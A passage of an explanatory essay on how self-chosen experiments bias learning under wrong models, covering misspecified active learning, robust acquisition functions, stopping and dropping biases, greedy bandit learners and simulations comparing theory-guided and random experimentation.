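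For example, suppose σ is 1 and *a* and *b* start out independent, each with variance 1. The first test gives 0.79 bits at either end and 0.5 bits in the centre. If the agent tests +1, the next test gives 0.79 bits at −1 and 0.37 in the centre. After both, another test gives 0.37 bits at either end and 0.21 in the centre. Because *v*(*x*) depends only on the settings already tested, not on their results, even a very strange result could not make this agent test the centre.

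Once the noise averages out, the results are 1 at both ends, and the agent fits the line *y* = 1. This matches all its data. Over the whole interval, however, its mean squared error is

average of (1 − *x*²)² = 1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, or 0.533

An agent that spreads its tests evenly fits *y* = 1/3, the average height of the parabola. Its error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or 0.089, one-sixth of the error from the self-chosen data. Neither line matches the parabola, but the line from the self-chosen data is exact at the two ends, where *y* = 1/3 is off by 2/3. If the target distribution contained only the ends, the self-chosen data would have been better.

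The agent's error bars are also narrowest where its line is furthest from the truth. After *n* tests split between the ends, the variance of the fitted height is close to σ²(1 + *x*²)/*n*, which is smallest at *x* = 0. With σ = 0.1 and 100 tests, the agent would report a height of 1.00 ± 0.01 at *x* = 0, where the true height is 0.

A straight line can pass through any two points, so checking the fit to data from only two settings cannot reveal a curve. Repeating the tests at those settings only gives more precise estimates of the noise and the average result at each one.

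A larger model class would solve this particular problem. For quadratic curves, the D-optimal design puts a third of the tests at each of −1, 0 and 1, which is enough to find *x*² exactly. But if the true curve also contained the term *x*³ − *x*, an agent using this design would miss it, because *x*³ − *x* is zero at all three settings.

Testing some settings at random is a more general precaution. With σ = 0.1, a single random test has an 84% chance of landing where the line *y* = 1 is off by more than three standard deviations of the noise. But adding a few random results to the same fit hardly improves it:

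| Share of tests at random settings | Fitted line | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | *y* = 1 | 0.533 |
| 10% | *y* = 0.933 | 0.449 |
| 50% | *y* = 0.667 | 0.200 |
| All | *y* = 0.333 | 0.089 |

A small random check sample is therefore much better at exposing this error than at repairing it. To repair it, the agent must change the model or give the random results more weight.

### Where the error comes from

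Tang and colleagues split such errors into three parts. Let *f*\* be the truth, *f̄* the member of the model class that is best over the target distribution, and *f̂* the one the agent learned. Writing the agent's error as (*f̂* − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *f*\*) and squaring it gives

mean squared error = E[(*f̄* − *f*\*)²] + E[(*f̂* − *f̄*)²] + 2E[(*f̄* − *f*\*)(*f̂* − *f̄*)]

with the averages taken over the target distribution. The first term is misspecification bias, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is estimation bias, the distance between what the agent learned and the best it could have learned. The third is a cross term, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification when it is positive and de-amplification when it is negative. It is negative when the agent's estimation errors tend to push against the errors built into the model class.

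In the parabola example, *f*\* = *x*², *f̄* = 1/3 and *f̂* = 1. The three terms are

8/15 = 4/45 + 20/45 + 0

Five-sixths of the agent's error therefore comes from its choice of test points. Estimation bias usually shrinks as data accumulate, but here it stays at 20/45 however many times the agent tests the ends. The cross term is zero because 1/3 − *x*² averages to zero over the interval. In nonlinear models the cross term can be nonzero, but a negative one can at most cancel the estimation bias, because no model in the class has a lower error than *f̄*.

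Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, which depends on the largest ratio between how often a setting occurs in the target distribution and how often the agent tests it. For the agent that tests only the ends, this ratio is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If a tenth of the tests are at random settings, the ratio is 10 and the limit with unlimited data is about 11.6, while the actual error is 0.449. The theorem supports including some representative data, but in this example the limit is too loose to give a useful estimate of the error. The paper leaves the tightness of the limit to future work.

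### Worse models and noisier models

Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 tests each, in which the true curve was a quadratic with varying coefficients. When the agent assumed a quadratic or cubic curve, choosing tests by expected information gain reduced the error faster than random testing, though both methods levelled off at the same error. When the agent assumed a straight line, choosing tests by expected information gain did worse than random testing.

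They measured active learning bias as the proportion by which the agent's expected loss exceeds the loss of the best member of its class. This bias grew with the degree of misspecification, both for lines fitted to quadratic curves and for quadratic curves fitted to cubic ones. They had expected this because a more mistaken agent would choose worse settings. However, the chosen settings in these models do not depend on the truth, so the same settings must have caused more bias when the model was further from the truth. In the parabola example, where the truth is *y* = *cx*², doubling *c* quadruples the error from both the self-chosen and the evenly spread data, and the gap between them grows from 0.44 to 1.78.

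A higher noise assumption had the opposite effect. When Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed standard deviation tenfold and left the real noise unchanged, the bias almost disappeared. The new assumption also slightly changed which settings the agent chose, so they repeated the runs with the original settings, and the bias fell by nearly the same amount. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the wider range of results that the agent expected.

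This improvement is more limited than it sounds, because the simulations scored an agent by the probability it had given to each new result, which penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. In the parabola example, an agent that assumes ten times the noise still tests only the ends and, with enough data, still fits *y* = 1. Its mean squared error remains 8/15, but the penalty for that error in the probability score falls by a factor of 100. The wider error bars are still useful to anyone who has to act on the conclusion.

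Sloman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of risky choices. The agent picked from 200 gambles to learn a person's preferences, assuming the person followed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. The simulated person instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real decisions better. Choosing gambles by expected information gain again led to worse predictions than choosing them at random, although the size of the bias was less closely related to how misspecified the model was. When the simulated person did follow expected utility theory, choosing gambles by expected information gain helped the agent learn faster and did no harm.

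The suggested remedies are to test the model class for misspecification, assume more noise, or reserve some trials for exploration. All of these have drawbacks. For example, an agent that assumes more noise needs more data to reach a firm conclusion, when one reason to choose experiments is to need less data.

### An experiment the agent never runs

The agent in the parabola example could have gained some information in the centre, but it could always have gained more at the ends. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which the experiment that would reveal the model's error has no value to the agent.

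The agent can choose between two experiments. According to its model, the first gives θ plus normally distributed noise, and the second gives zero plus the same noise. The second is like a blank run, with no sample in the instrument. The model is right about the first experiment but wrong about the second, which has a true mean of Δ instead of zero.

Suppose the agent's initial uncertainty about θ is a normal distribution with variance *v*₀. After *n* runs of the first experiment, the variance is

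*vₙ* = 1/(1/*v*₀ + *n*/σ²)

and another run would yield

½ log(1 + *vₙ*/σ²)

This amount shrinks as the agent learns but stays above zero for every finite *n*. The blank yields zero, because under the agent's model its result is independent of θ. An agent that maximises expected information gain will therefore always run the first experiment. Since that experiment behaves as the model predicts, none of its results can reveal that the model is wrong about the blank.

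With *v*₀ and σ both equal to 1, the first run provides 0.5 bits of information and the hundredth about 0.007. The agent would still prefer a millionth repeat to measuring the blank for the first time. Its estimate of θ is correct and becomes very precise, but its error about the blank is entrenched and carries into any later conclusion that relies on the blank.

The blank is worth nothing only because the agent is completely certain that there is no offset. If the agent allowed for an unknown offset with a variance of 0.01, the blank would be worth 0.007 bits, and the agent would run it after about 100 repeats of the first experiment. But an agent that stops once no experiment is worth at least 0.01 bits would stop after 71 repeats, before running the blank. The agent also cannot allow for an offset unless somebody has thought of it.

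Ma and colleagues propose choosing experiments that test the model class as a whole. Their system pairs a specific change to the model with an experiment, then calculates how well the old class could fit the results that the changed model predicts. The old class must fit all of them with a single value of θ, because fitting θ separately for each experiment could hide the conflict between them.

In an example with two experiments, the score for separating the model class from the truth is 2*w*(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of tests that go to one of them. The score is zero if all the tests go to one experiment and highest when the split is even. The same pattern appears in the parabola example. If a share *q* of the tests is in the centre and the rest are split equally between the ends, the best line has a mean squared error of *q*(1 − *q*). An agent looking for evidence against straight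 lines would therefore put half its tests in the centre, whereas the agent trying to learn the best line put none there.

The system combines this score with a sequential test for when to reject the class. In simulated dynamical systems, it recovered the missing mechanism more often than competing methods. However, it can only choose kinds of change from a human-written list. If the missing mechanism is of another kind, the system can at most report that the list is insufficient.

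### Acquisition functions that allow for a wrong model

Another approach keeps the model class and changes how the agent scores experiments. Tang and colleagues designed an acquisition function called R-IDeA, for "representative, informative and de-amplifying". It multiplies three factors:

EIG(ξ) × (1 − λ *D*₁/*D*₀) × *S*(ξ)

*D*₀ measures the distance between the settings tested so far and the target distribution, and *D*₁ is the same distance after adding the proposed test. The second factor favours tests that make the data more representative, with a strength set by λ. For the third factor, the agent trains a second model that fits the existing data but makes different predictions from the first. *S*(ξ) rises towards 1 as the gap between the two models' predictions at the proposed setting exceeds a threshold, τ.

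The justification for the third factor has a gap. Tang and colleagues state a theorem that if *f̂* is far enough from *f̄* at some setting, the estimation error there must offset the model's built-in error. But the distance between *f̂* and *f̄* doesn't determine whether the two errors have opposite signs. In the parabola example, a current fit of *y* = 5/3 would be 4/3 from the best line everywhere, which meets the theorem's condition. Yet the errors have opposite signs only where *x* is below about −0.58 or above 0.58, and they reinforce each other between those values. Testing where two plausible models disagree can still be a good rule of thumb, but the case for this factor rests on the experiments.

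In the first of these experiments, the true function was a parabola, the model was a straight line, and the agent could run ten tests. On average over 20 runs, ordinary expected information gain did worse than random testing. Using the first two factors of R-IDeA together did better than random testing, and using all three did best. When the researchers added a cubic term to the true function, R-IDeA's advantage over random testing shrank but did not disappear.

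R-IDeA also had the lowest error in the main comparisons on two harder problems, locating two sound sources and deciding when to take blood samples after giving a drug. In both, its data were less representative than any other method's. Representative data are therefore not the only way to limit the damage from a wrong model.

The results depended on the settings of λ and τ. With λ at 0.25, R-IDeA did worse than random testing on the blood-sampling problem. With λ at 1, it did better than random testing on that problem but worse on the sound-source problem. Tang and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew the truth. An agent in a laboratory could not make this comparison, and the paper leaves the choice of settings to future work. The agent also has to know its target distribution.

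R-IDeA multiplies the expected information gain by a second factor, so an experiment with zero expected information gain still scores zero. In the case of the blank, suppose the agent has already run the first experiment. Repeating it leaves the distance from the target distribution unchanged, so the second factor is 1 − λ. If λ is below 1 and *S* is above zero, the repeat still has a positive score, while the blank still scores zero.

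Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The agent chooses how to pick experiments, and an adversary then chooses the true process that makes those experiments least informative, within a fixed KL divergence from the agent's model. The agent looks for the experiments that do best in this worst case, a strategy known as maximin. The solution contains a number α between 0 and 1 that represents how much the agent trusts its model. At α = 1 the agent scores experiments by ordinary expected information gain. At lower values the score changes, and the agent also gives each result less weight when it updates its beliefs.

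They tested this on fitting a line and on dividing participants between the two groups of an A/B test, which compares two versions of something. The table shows the typical error in the estimated parameters for random designs and for designs that maximise the score.

| Problem | Trust in the model (α) | Error, random design | Error, chosen design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a line | 1 (ordinary) | 0.682 | 0.257 |
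| Fitting a line | 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| A/B test | 1 (ordinary) | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| A/B test | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

For the line, choosing the design cut the error by more than half even with the ordinary method, and maximin design reduced it by only another 4%. For the A/B test, the maximin method reduced the error of the chosen design by about a third. But in both problems, the agent was wrong only about the noise. In the line problem, extreme results were more common than it assumed, but the average results did lie on a straight line. If a model has the right averages, it does not lead the agent to the wrong line, wherever the agent tests.

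The method would not help the agent in the parabola example. For a straight line with normal noise, the maximin score is ½ log(1 + α*v*(*x*)/σ²), which increases with *v*(*x*), so the agent still tests only the two ends. The blank still scores zero.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) changes how the agent learns from each result. The method replaces the probability of a result under the model with a loss function, which can limit the influence of results that look like errors. A number called the learning rate controls how strongly the data affect the agent's beliefs. The acquisition function uses the same loss, so results that the agent would distrust also count for less when it chooses an experiment.

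Barlas and colleagues tried the method on four problems, with outliers in the data and with a wrong assumption about the noise. On the problem of locating two objects from signal strengths, it beat the ordinary method when the data had outliers, but the ordinary method performed well under the wrong noise assumption. In a drug study with five measurements, it often did best under both kinds of misspecification but fell behind when the model was correct. One version got worse in the drug study as data accumulated, probably because the learning rate was unsuitable. The experimenter has to choose this rate before seeing any data. The team also ran R-IDeA on the drug problem but left it off their graph because its error under misspecification was so much higher than that of the other methods.

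None of these tests involved a model with the wrong shape, and in that case resistance to outliers could do harm. One of the loss functions gives less weight to a result the further it lies from the agent's prediction. Suppose the agent in the parabola example has fitted *y* = 1 and then runs a single check at *x* = 0, with noise of 0.1. The result is close to 0, about ten standard deviations from the prediction. If the loss function uses the noise level as its scale, this result gets about a hundredth of the weight of a result that agrees with the line.

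## Bias from dropping, repeating and stopping experiments

An agent that uses early results to decide how many more experiments to run can report averages that are wrong in a predictable direction, even if it has the right model and accurate instruments.

A fair coin scored 0 for tails and 1 for heads has a true average of 0.5. It can stand for any line of experiments whose results vary by chance, such as a synthesis that works half the time. One agent abandons the line if the first toss is tails and tosses once more if it is heads. Another agent stops if the first toss is heads and tosses once more if it is tails. Each reports the average score of its tosses.

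| Rule | Tosses | Probability | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after a 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| | 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| | 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| | **Expected** | | **0.375** |
| Stop at the first 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| | 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| | **Expected** | | **0.625** |

Neither agent hid or misread a toss. Under the dropping rule, an unlucky first toss has no second toss to offset it, while a lucky one is followed by a second toss that, on average, pulls the estimate back towards 0.5. Under the stopping rule, the unlucky first toss gets the second toss and the lucky one doesn't.

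An analyst with the raw tosses from many such lines could pool them to recover the true average, because under both rules a line yields on average 0.75 heads in 1.5 tosses, a ratio of 0.5. But pooling works only if every line has the same true average. Suppose half the lines always succeed and the other half always fail. An agent that drops a line after a 0 runs two tests on each good line and one on each bad line, so two-thirds of the pooled tests are successes. Averaging the lines' success rates, with each line counted equally, would give the correct figure of one-half.

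This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent's way of choosing experiments cancels out of Bayes' rule. After a single 0, an agent that began by treating every average from 0 to 1 as equally likely would estimate the coin's average as 1/3, not 0. Across many coins whose true averages were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's estimates would be right on average, but the plain averages of short, dropped lines would not necessarily be.

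### Which way the bias runs

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the dropping effect is general. They showed that the expected average of every option is at or below its true value if two conditions hold. The first is that a better average so far never makes an option less likely to be tested next. The second is that when the agent passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it chooses.

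In their smallest example, an agent tosses two coins once each and gives a third toss to whichever did better, or to the first coin if they tie. If the coins have true averages μ₁ and μ₂, the bias of the first coin's average is

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

With two fair coins, the bias in each coin's average is −0.0625. If the second coin always lands heads, the bias for a fair first coin is −0.125. This case is the same as the dropping rule in the table, because the third toss always goes to the second coin when the first coin gives a 0.

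Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, called the title of the earlier paper misleading for practitioners. Its theorem covers an option that the analyst picked in advance, at a time fixed in advance. Ending an experiment because the results look good, known as optional stopping, pushes averages up. If an agent tosses a coin until the first 1, with no limit on the number of tosses, the expected average is

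μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ)

If an agent repeats an experiment until it first succeeds and then stops, the success rate it observes will average 0.69 for a process that works half the time. For a process that works 10% of the time, the average is 0.26, more than double the true rate.

Reporting the best of several options also pushes averages up. Among 100 readings of pure noise, the highest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. A laboratory that optimises a material may at once favour promising conditions, stop when one is good enough and report that one. Shin and colleagues proved that, for one widely studied algorithm, the net effect is to overestimate the option it finally picks. In general the effects can cancel or leave a bias in either direction, so a reader can't correct a reported yield without knowing the rules the agent followed.

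### Incomplete learning

Dropping an option too early can also leave an agent permanently with the wrong choice. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. A greedy learner always picks the option with the best average so far. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall a classic example in which the learner tries each option once, the best one returns 0 and another returns 1. The best option's average is now 0 and the other's always stays above 0, so the learner never tries the best option again. If the two options succeed 60% and 50% of the time, this happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs, however long the runs are.

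Economists call this problem incomplete learning and have studied it in sellers trying to find the right price. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller choosing from a finite set of prices. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he showed that this seller may never learn the true demand. The seller in his model followed the best possible policy for someone who values profit now above profit later, not a greedy one. It can therefore be rational to stop learning if more information would cost more than it is worth. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that under general conditions beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth.

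An example from Harrison and colleagues shows how learning can stop even though the model class contains the truth. A seller knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5. Now suppose the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3. The expected chance of a sale is then

⅓(1.4 − 0.9*p*) + ⅔(0.8 − 0.3*p*) = 1 − 0.5*p*

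and the expected revenue, *p*(1 − 0.5*p*), is highest at exactly *p* = 1. A seller who maximises revenue from the next customer charges 1, and whether that customer buys reveals nothing about which formula is right. The belief stays at 2/3 and the price stays at 1. The best price is either 0.78 or 1.33, so the seller loses 6 to 8% of the achievable revenue on every sale. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts from other beliefs can drift to the same price. They also modified the seller's policy in two ways, each of which keeps the total expected loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

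Slivkins and colleagues worked out when a greedy learner can get stuck, for any finite model class that contains the truth. It can get stuck if the class also contains a "decoy", an alternative explanation that makes an inferior option look best and correctly predicts what that option yields. The learner may then choose the inferior option forever, because nothing it observes there counts against the decoy. The proof shows only that this chance is above zero, and it may be very small. Without a decoy, a greedy learner succeeds, but so would almost any sensible method.

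Sharing the work among many agents does not solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) considers a series of agents who see all earlier results and make one short-sighted choice each, and proves that all but a few of them may end up choosing the worse option. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) studied agents who have several tries each and can use what they learn along the way. They found that these agents do explore within their own tries, but that the group still fails with positive probability for any fixed number of tries per agent. They had users of AI services and online shoppers in mind, but research agents that share a database of results and each run a short project would be in a similar position.

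How often learners get stuck depends on the problem. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested learners on a simulated bandit with 500 choices per run. In 46.5% of its runs, a greedy rule never chose the best option in the last 250 choices. The language model Llama-3.1 8B failed in the same way in 18 of 20 runs when they set it to always give its most probable answer. This is weak evidence about current research agents, because the model is small and dates from 2024, and it was run only 20 times.

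Training can make the problem harder to notice. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on bandit problems until the models earned average rewards comparable to those of standard algorithms. The trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to abandon the best option early, but a developer who looked only at average reward would have seen an improvement.

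For an agent that only wants good results, some risk of getting stuck may be worth taking. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, point out that exploring costs something on every run, while a greedy rule loses heavily only on the runs in which it settles on the wrong option. They keep the greedy rule but score each option by

(successes + α)/(tests + β)

In the example with success rates of 60% and 50%, setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the best option a score of 1 after one failure. Once the other option has failed twice, its score drops below 1 and the learner returns to the best option. Raising α makes the chance of settling on the wrong option fall exponentially, but requires more tests on weak options. With well-chosen values, this rule matched or beat leading exploration methods in extensive simulations.

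Those simulations measured total reward. An agent meant to learn how a system behaves also needs good estimates for the options that seem less rewarding, but a greedy rule collects too little data on those options and biases their estimates downwards.

### Reweighting by the probability of selection

The bias from dropping can be removed if the agent leaves part of the decision to chance and keeps a record of the odds. Suppose that after a 0 the agent makes the second toss with probability 0.2, and that after a 1 it always makes it. The analyst gives a second toss that follows a 0 a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so that it stands for itself and for the four that the agent skipped on average. The estimate for each line is

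(first toss + weight × second toss)/2

where the weight is 5 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, and a skipped toss adds nothing. Two heads give an estimate of 1, heads then tails gives 0.5, tails then heads gives 2.5, and everything else gives 0. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.5

which is correct. The calculation works for any coin, so it also handles the mixture of good and bad lines that defeated pooling.

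Weighting removes the bias but increases the variance. A single weighted estimate can be 2.5, even though the true value cannot exceed 1, and the estimates are correct only when averaged with the many zeros. The variance of the weighted estimate is 0.375, three times what it would be if the agent always tossed twice. The unweighted average under the same rule has an expected value of 0.4 and a variance of 0.165. For a single line, the biased estimate is usually closer to the truth. The weighted estimate has the smaller mean squared error only when the analyst averages more than 21 lines, because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

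A simpler alternative is to use only the first toss of every line. These tosses are a fair sample, so they give an unbiased estimate, with a variance of 0.25. Reweighting has a lower variance only if the agent repeats after a 0 more than a third of the time. It can in principle remove bias even when selection probabilities are small, but it then makes poor use of the data.

If an agent never tosses again after a 0, no weight can replace the missing results. An agent that never repeats an experiment after a failure would collect the same data from an instrument that always works on the second attempt after failing on the first as from one whose attempts are independent. An analyst who is sure that the attempts are independent can still rely on the first ones, but cannot test that assumption with these data.

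The same applies to settings that an agent never tests. An acquisition function that always picks the top-scoring experiment gives every other experiment a probability of zero, so the agent has to add some randomness before it collects the data. The analyst also needs to know the probabilities, which is one reason to keep a selection log. In the parabola example, weighting would let a small share of random tests correct the fitted line, although the model would still be a line.

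### Tests that stay valid whenever the agent stops

Optional stopping distorts significance tests as well as averages. If there is no real effect, an agent that checks its results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a conventional test is significant at the 5% level will get a false positive about 14% of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, it is certain to get one eventually.

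Some tests avoid this by treating evidence as winnings in a fair game. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a coin is fair, and the alternative is that it lands heads 75% of the time. The agent starts with a score of 1. Each head multiplies the score by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the coin is fair, these factors average 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of ever reaching 40. The agent can therefore check after every toss and reject fairness as soon as the score reaches 40, with at most that risk of a false alarm. If the coin does land heads 75% of the time, this takes roughly 28 tosses.

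Ma and colleagues use this idea to decide when a whole model class has failed. Their ratio after *n* experiments is

*Eₙ* = ∏ *q*(*yₛ*) / max over θ of ∏ *p*(*yₛ* | θ)

where both products run over all the results so far. The numerator is the probability that a rival prediction gave to the results, and the agent has to fix that prediction before each result arrives. The denominator is the best fit that any single θ in the current class can achieve in hindsight. If the class does contain the truth, this best fit is at least as good as the fit of the true θ. The ratio is therefore never larger than the score in a fair game, and the same limit on false alarms applies. It holds even though the agent uses earlier results to choose its experiments.

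An agent risks a false alarm each time it revises its model, so Ma and colleagues raise the threshold for rejection with each revision. They reject the first class at a ratio of 40, the second at 120 and the third at 240. This keeps the total risk of rejecting a correct class below 5%.

In simulations, the test wrongly rejected an adequate first class in 2.1% of cases, below its limit of 2.5%. It rejected 93.9% of the classes that lacked a recoverable mechanism, typically after about eight experiments. When the missing mechanism had only weak effects, the test rejected 80.5% and took about twice as many experiments.

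The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed errors. In the earlier example, the ratio cannot reveal the error about the blank because the agent never runs the blank. The final average can also be biased even when the test is valid. An agent that stops when the evidence for an effect crosses a threshold will tend to overstate the effect's size, for the same reason as the agent that stops at the first 1.

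### Active learning in practice

Machine-learning researchers have long used active learning to decide which examples people should label, with mixed results. Labelled data usually stay in use after the model that chose them is replaced. In 2019, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace therefore trained new models on data that an older model had selected, using language tasks such as text classification. The new models did not consistently outperform models trained on randomly selected data. Data chosen by a research agent could have the same weakness if other scientists reuse them to test a theory that the agent never considered.

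In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues studied systems that answer questions about images. A range of active learning methods failed to beat random selection, and the researchers traced much of this failure to groups of examples that the models could not learn, such as questions that require outside knowledge. The models remained uncertain about these examples, so the methods kept choosing them. Removing them from the pool made active learning more efficient. Uncertainty is a useful guide only if more data can reduce it. A laboratory agent could similarly waste experiments on a condition that is uncertain only because its results are noisy.

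Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, also writing in 2021, derived weights that remove the bias from actively chosen training data. Removing it helped in simple models such as linear regression. In large neural networks trained on little data, the bias could help because it partly offset the error from overfitting. This may explain why many successful applications had ignored the bias without obvious harm.

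More recent evidence from simulated experiments favours active choice more clearly. Ma and colleagues compared methods on 400 simulated systems. Each method had up to 32 experiments to find a mechanism that its starting model might lack. Spreading the experiments evenly recovered the exact mechanism in 47% of systems, and testing where the candidate models disagreed recovered it in 58%. Their own method recovered it in 89.5%, with fewer experiments.

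These conditions suited their method. They had trained it on 2,000 simulated systems with the same six broad kinds of missing mechanism, and the change the model needed was always on the method's human-written list. Even so, spreading experiments evenly did worst of the eight methods they compared. An agent that covers the whole design space may notice an error, but with only 32 experiments it may have too few in any one place to work out what the error is. Their method still gives a weight of 0.1 to exploring the full range of permitted experiments.

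## Simulations that compare ways of choosing experiments

Ma and colleagues found that spreading experiments evenly was the worst of eight ways to find a missing mechanism. Eight months earlier, *Against Theory-Motivated Experimentation* (2026), by Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman, had reached nearly the opposite result. It compared simulated scientists who let their theories guide their experiments with others who chose experiments at random, and found that the random choosers learned the most about their world.

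### Random choice against guided choice

The simulated world has several dimensions, each standing for a measurable property. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), a news release about the study, gives the example of an unknown alien species' height, weight and brain size. Observations form Gaussian clusters, which are clouds of points that are densest in the middle. Within a cluster, some properties vary together, so there is a pattern to learn.

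Each scientist's theory is a small autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it. The narrow layer cannot hold every detail, so the network reconstructs observations well only if it finds regularities in them. The scientists collect observations, retrain their networks, and share data and theories with one another.

Dubova and colleagues compared several strategies for choosing the next observation against a baseline of random choice. A confirming agent looked near points that its theory already explained well, while a falsifying agent looked near a point that its theory explained badly. Some agents ran what philosophers call crucial experiments, looking where two theories made different predictions. Others sought observations unlike any they already had.

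The first of the study's five experiments consisted of 9,060 runs of 300 observations each. Every theory received two scores. Perceived error, the only score available to the agents, measured how badly the theory explained the data they had collected. Actual error measured how badly it explained a representative sample of the whole world.

Compared with random choice, confirmation lowered perceived error by 433 and raised actual error by 1,228. These numbers are in the simulation's own units, so their direction matters more than their size. A confirming agent would have wrongly concluded that its method was better than random choice.

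Falsification and choosing by disagreement showed the same pattern, although it is less obvious why falsification should fail. According to a passage of the preprint quoted in Jessica Hullman's *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), all these agents gathered less diverse or less representative data, which were also easier to explain. Looking for novelty did not beat random choice either, probably because the points least like earlier ones tend to lie at the edges of the space, so an agent that always seeks them also gets an unrepresentative sample.

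In a comment under Hullman's post, Dubova wrote that all three researchers had expected falsification and crucial experiments to do better than random choice. They ran many more simulations to find out what had "gone wrong" and found no setting in which theory-guided agents ended up with better theories.

### Why ten per cent was not enough

The guided agents did worse even though they already had a natural remedy for entrenchment, a little random exploration. They made 10% of their choices at random, or about 30 of the 300 observations in a run.

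One likely reason is that, as in the parabola example, the guided nine-tenths of the data still dominate the fit. The random observations also have little effect on how successful a theory looks. Suppose a theory has an average error of 1 in the region an agent prefers and 10 everywhere else, and that the random observations all fall elsewhere. Over all its data, the agent sees an average error of

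0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

The random observations alone would have given 10. The agent has the evidence that its theory fails, but averages it away.

To use that evidence, an agent would have to score its theory on the random observations separately, before training on them. The simulated agents instead judged their theories on all the data they had collected. The result is therefore evidence against mixing a few random experiments into the rest, but not against setting aside a random sample for testing.

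### What the result depends on

Random choice needs a range to draw from. In the simulation, the design space had known limits, and everything worth learning lay inside them. Hullman points out that anyone who samples a space at random already has at least an implicit theory of what the space contains. If that theory makes the range too wide, random choice quickly becomes wasteful. Suppose an experiment has eight settings, and the range for each is twice as wide as necessary. Only about 1 in 256 (2⁸) random experiments would then have all eight settings within their relevant ranges, so 300 experiments would yield about one useful observation.

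The measure of success also favours random choice, because actual error is an average over the whole world and random sampling is designed to represent that whole world. Some of Hullman's readers objected to this measure. One argued that scientists want useful accuracy, even if they must give up some useless accuracy, and that a robust explanation of one interesting pattern is more valuable than confirmation that nothing interesting happens elsewhere.

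The difference is largest when an agent is looking for a single good material. Suppose a recipe has eight ingredients with ten possible amounts each, which makes 100 million combinations. If the ingredients act independently, the agent can vary one at a time, keep the best amount of each, and find the best recipe in at most 80 tests. If it tested 80 random recipes instead, its chance of including the best one would be less than one in a million. Varying one ingredient at a time would teach the agent almost nothing about bad recipes, but that would not matter for this goal.

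This advantage shrinks if the ingredients interact. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) compares such searches to exploring a landscape in which height represents quality. On a smooth landscape with one peak, any reasonable method finds the top. On a rugged one, an agent that always goes uphill can get stuck on a lower peak, so wider exploration becomes valuable again.

The study also tests only a narrow version of falsification. A scientist who wants to refute a theory usually works out what it predicts in some new situation and checks the prediction that seems most likely to fail. The simulated agent instead collects more data near a failure it has already found and retrains its network until the failure becomes less serious, which may explain how a strategy meant to find errors lowered perceived error. It has no way to look for failures in places it has never visited, apart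 from its occasional random choices.

The reader who argued for useful accuracy also objected that a simulation without simple laws could be misleading, since scientists often believe such laws describe the world. In a world of separate clusters, an agent learns little about one cluster by studying another. The agent that found a threshold by halving could rule out half the range with one test because a single rule covered the whole line. Without such a rule, an agent gains much less from choosing its experiments cleverly.

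A case from economics suggests that the problem also arises outside simulations. A commenter on Hullman's post recalled a dispute in behavioural game theory over whether Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction of how rational players act, describes what people do. Researchers who believed in it kept finding that it predicted well, while sceptics kept finding that it predicted badly. The number of possible games is immense, and each camp tended to pick games that suited its view, so researchers proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games. This is one reader's recollection, but it shows how researchers can use a theory to make predictions while choosing the tests at random.

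Dubova warns of a cycle in which scientists collect data in a way that seems good, grow confident, and learn little. She does not recommend dropping designed experiments, according to the Santa Fe Institute.

### A test with models of human thinking

*An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in simulations that more closely resemble real research. It replaced the Gaussian clusters with four published models of human behaviour. These describe how people sort objects into categories, choose between gambles, switch between tasks, and perform the Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The study also replaced the autoencoders with logistic regression, a common statistical method for predicting choices.

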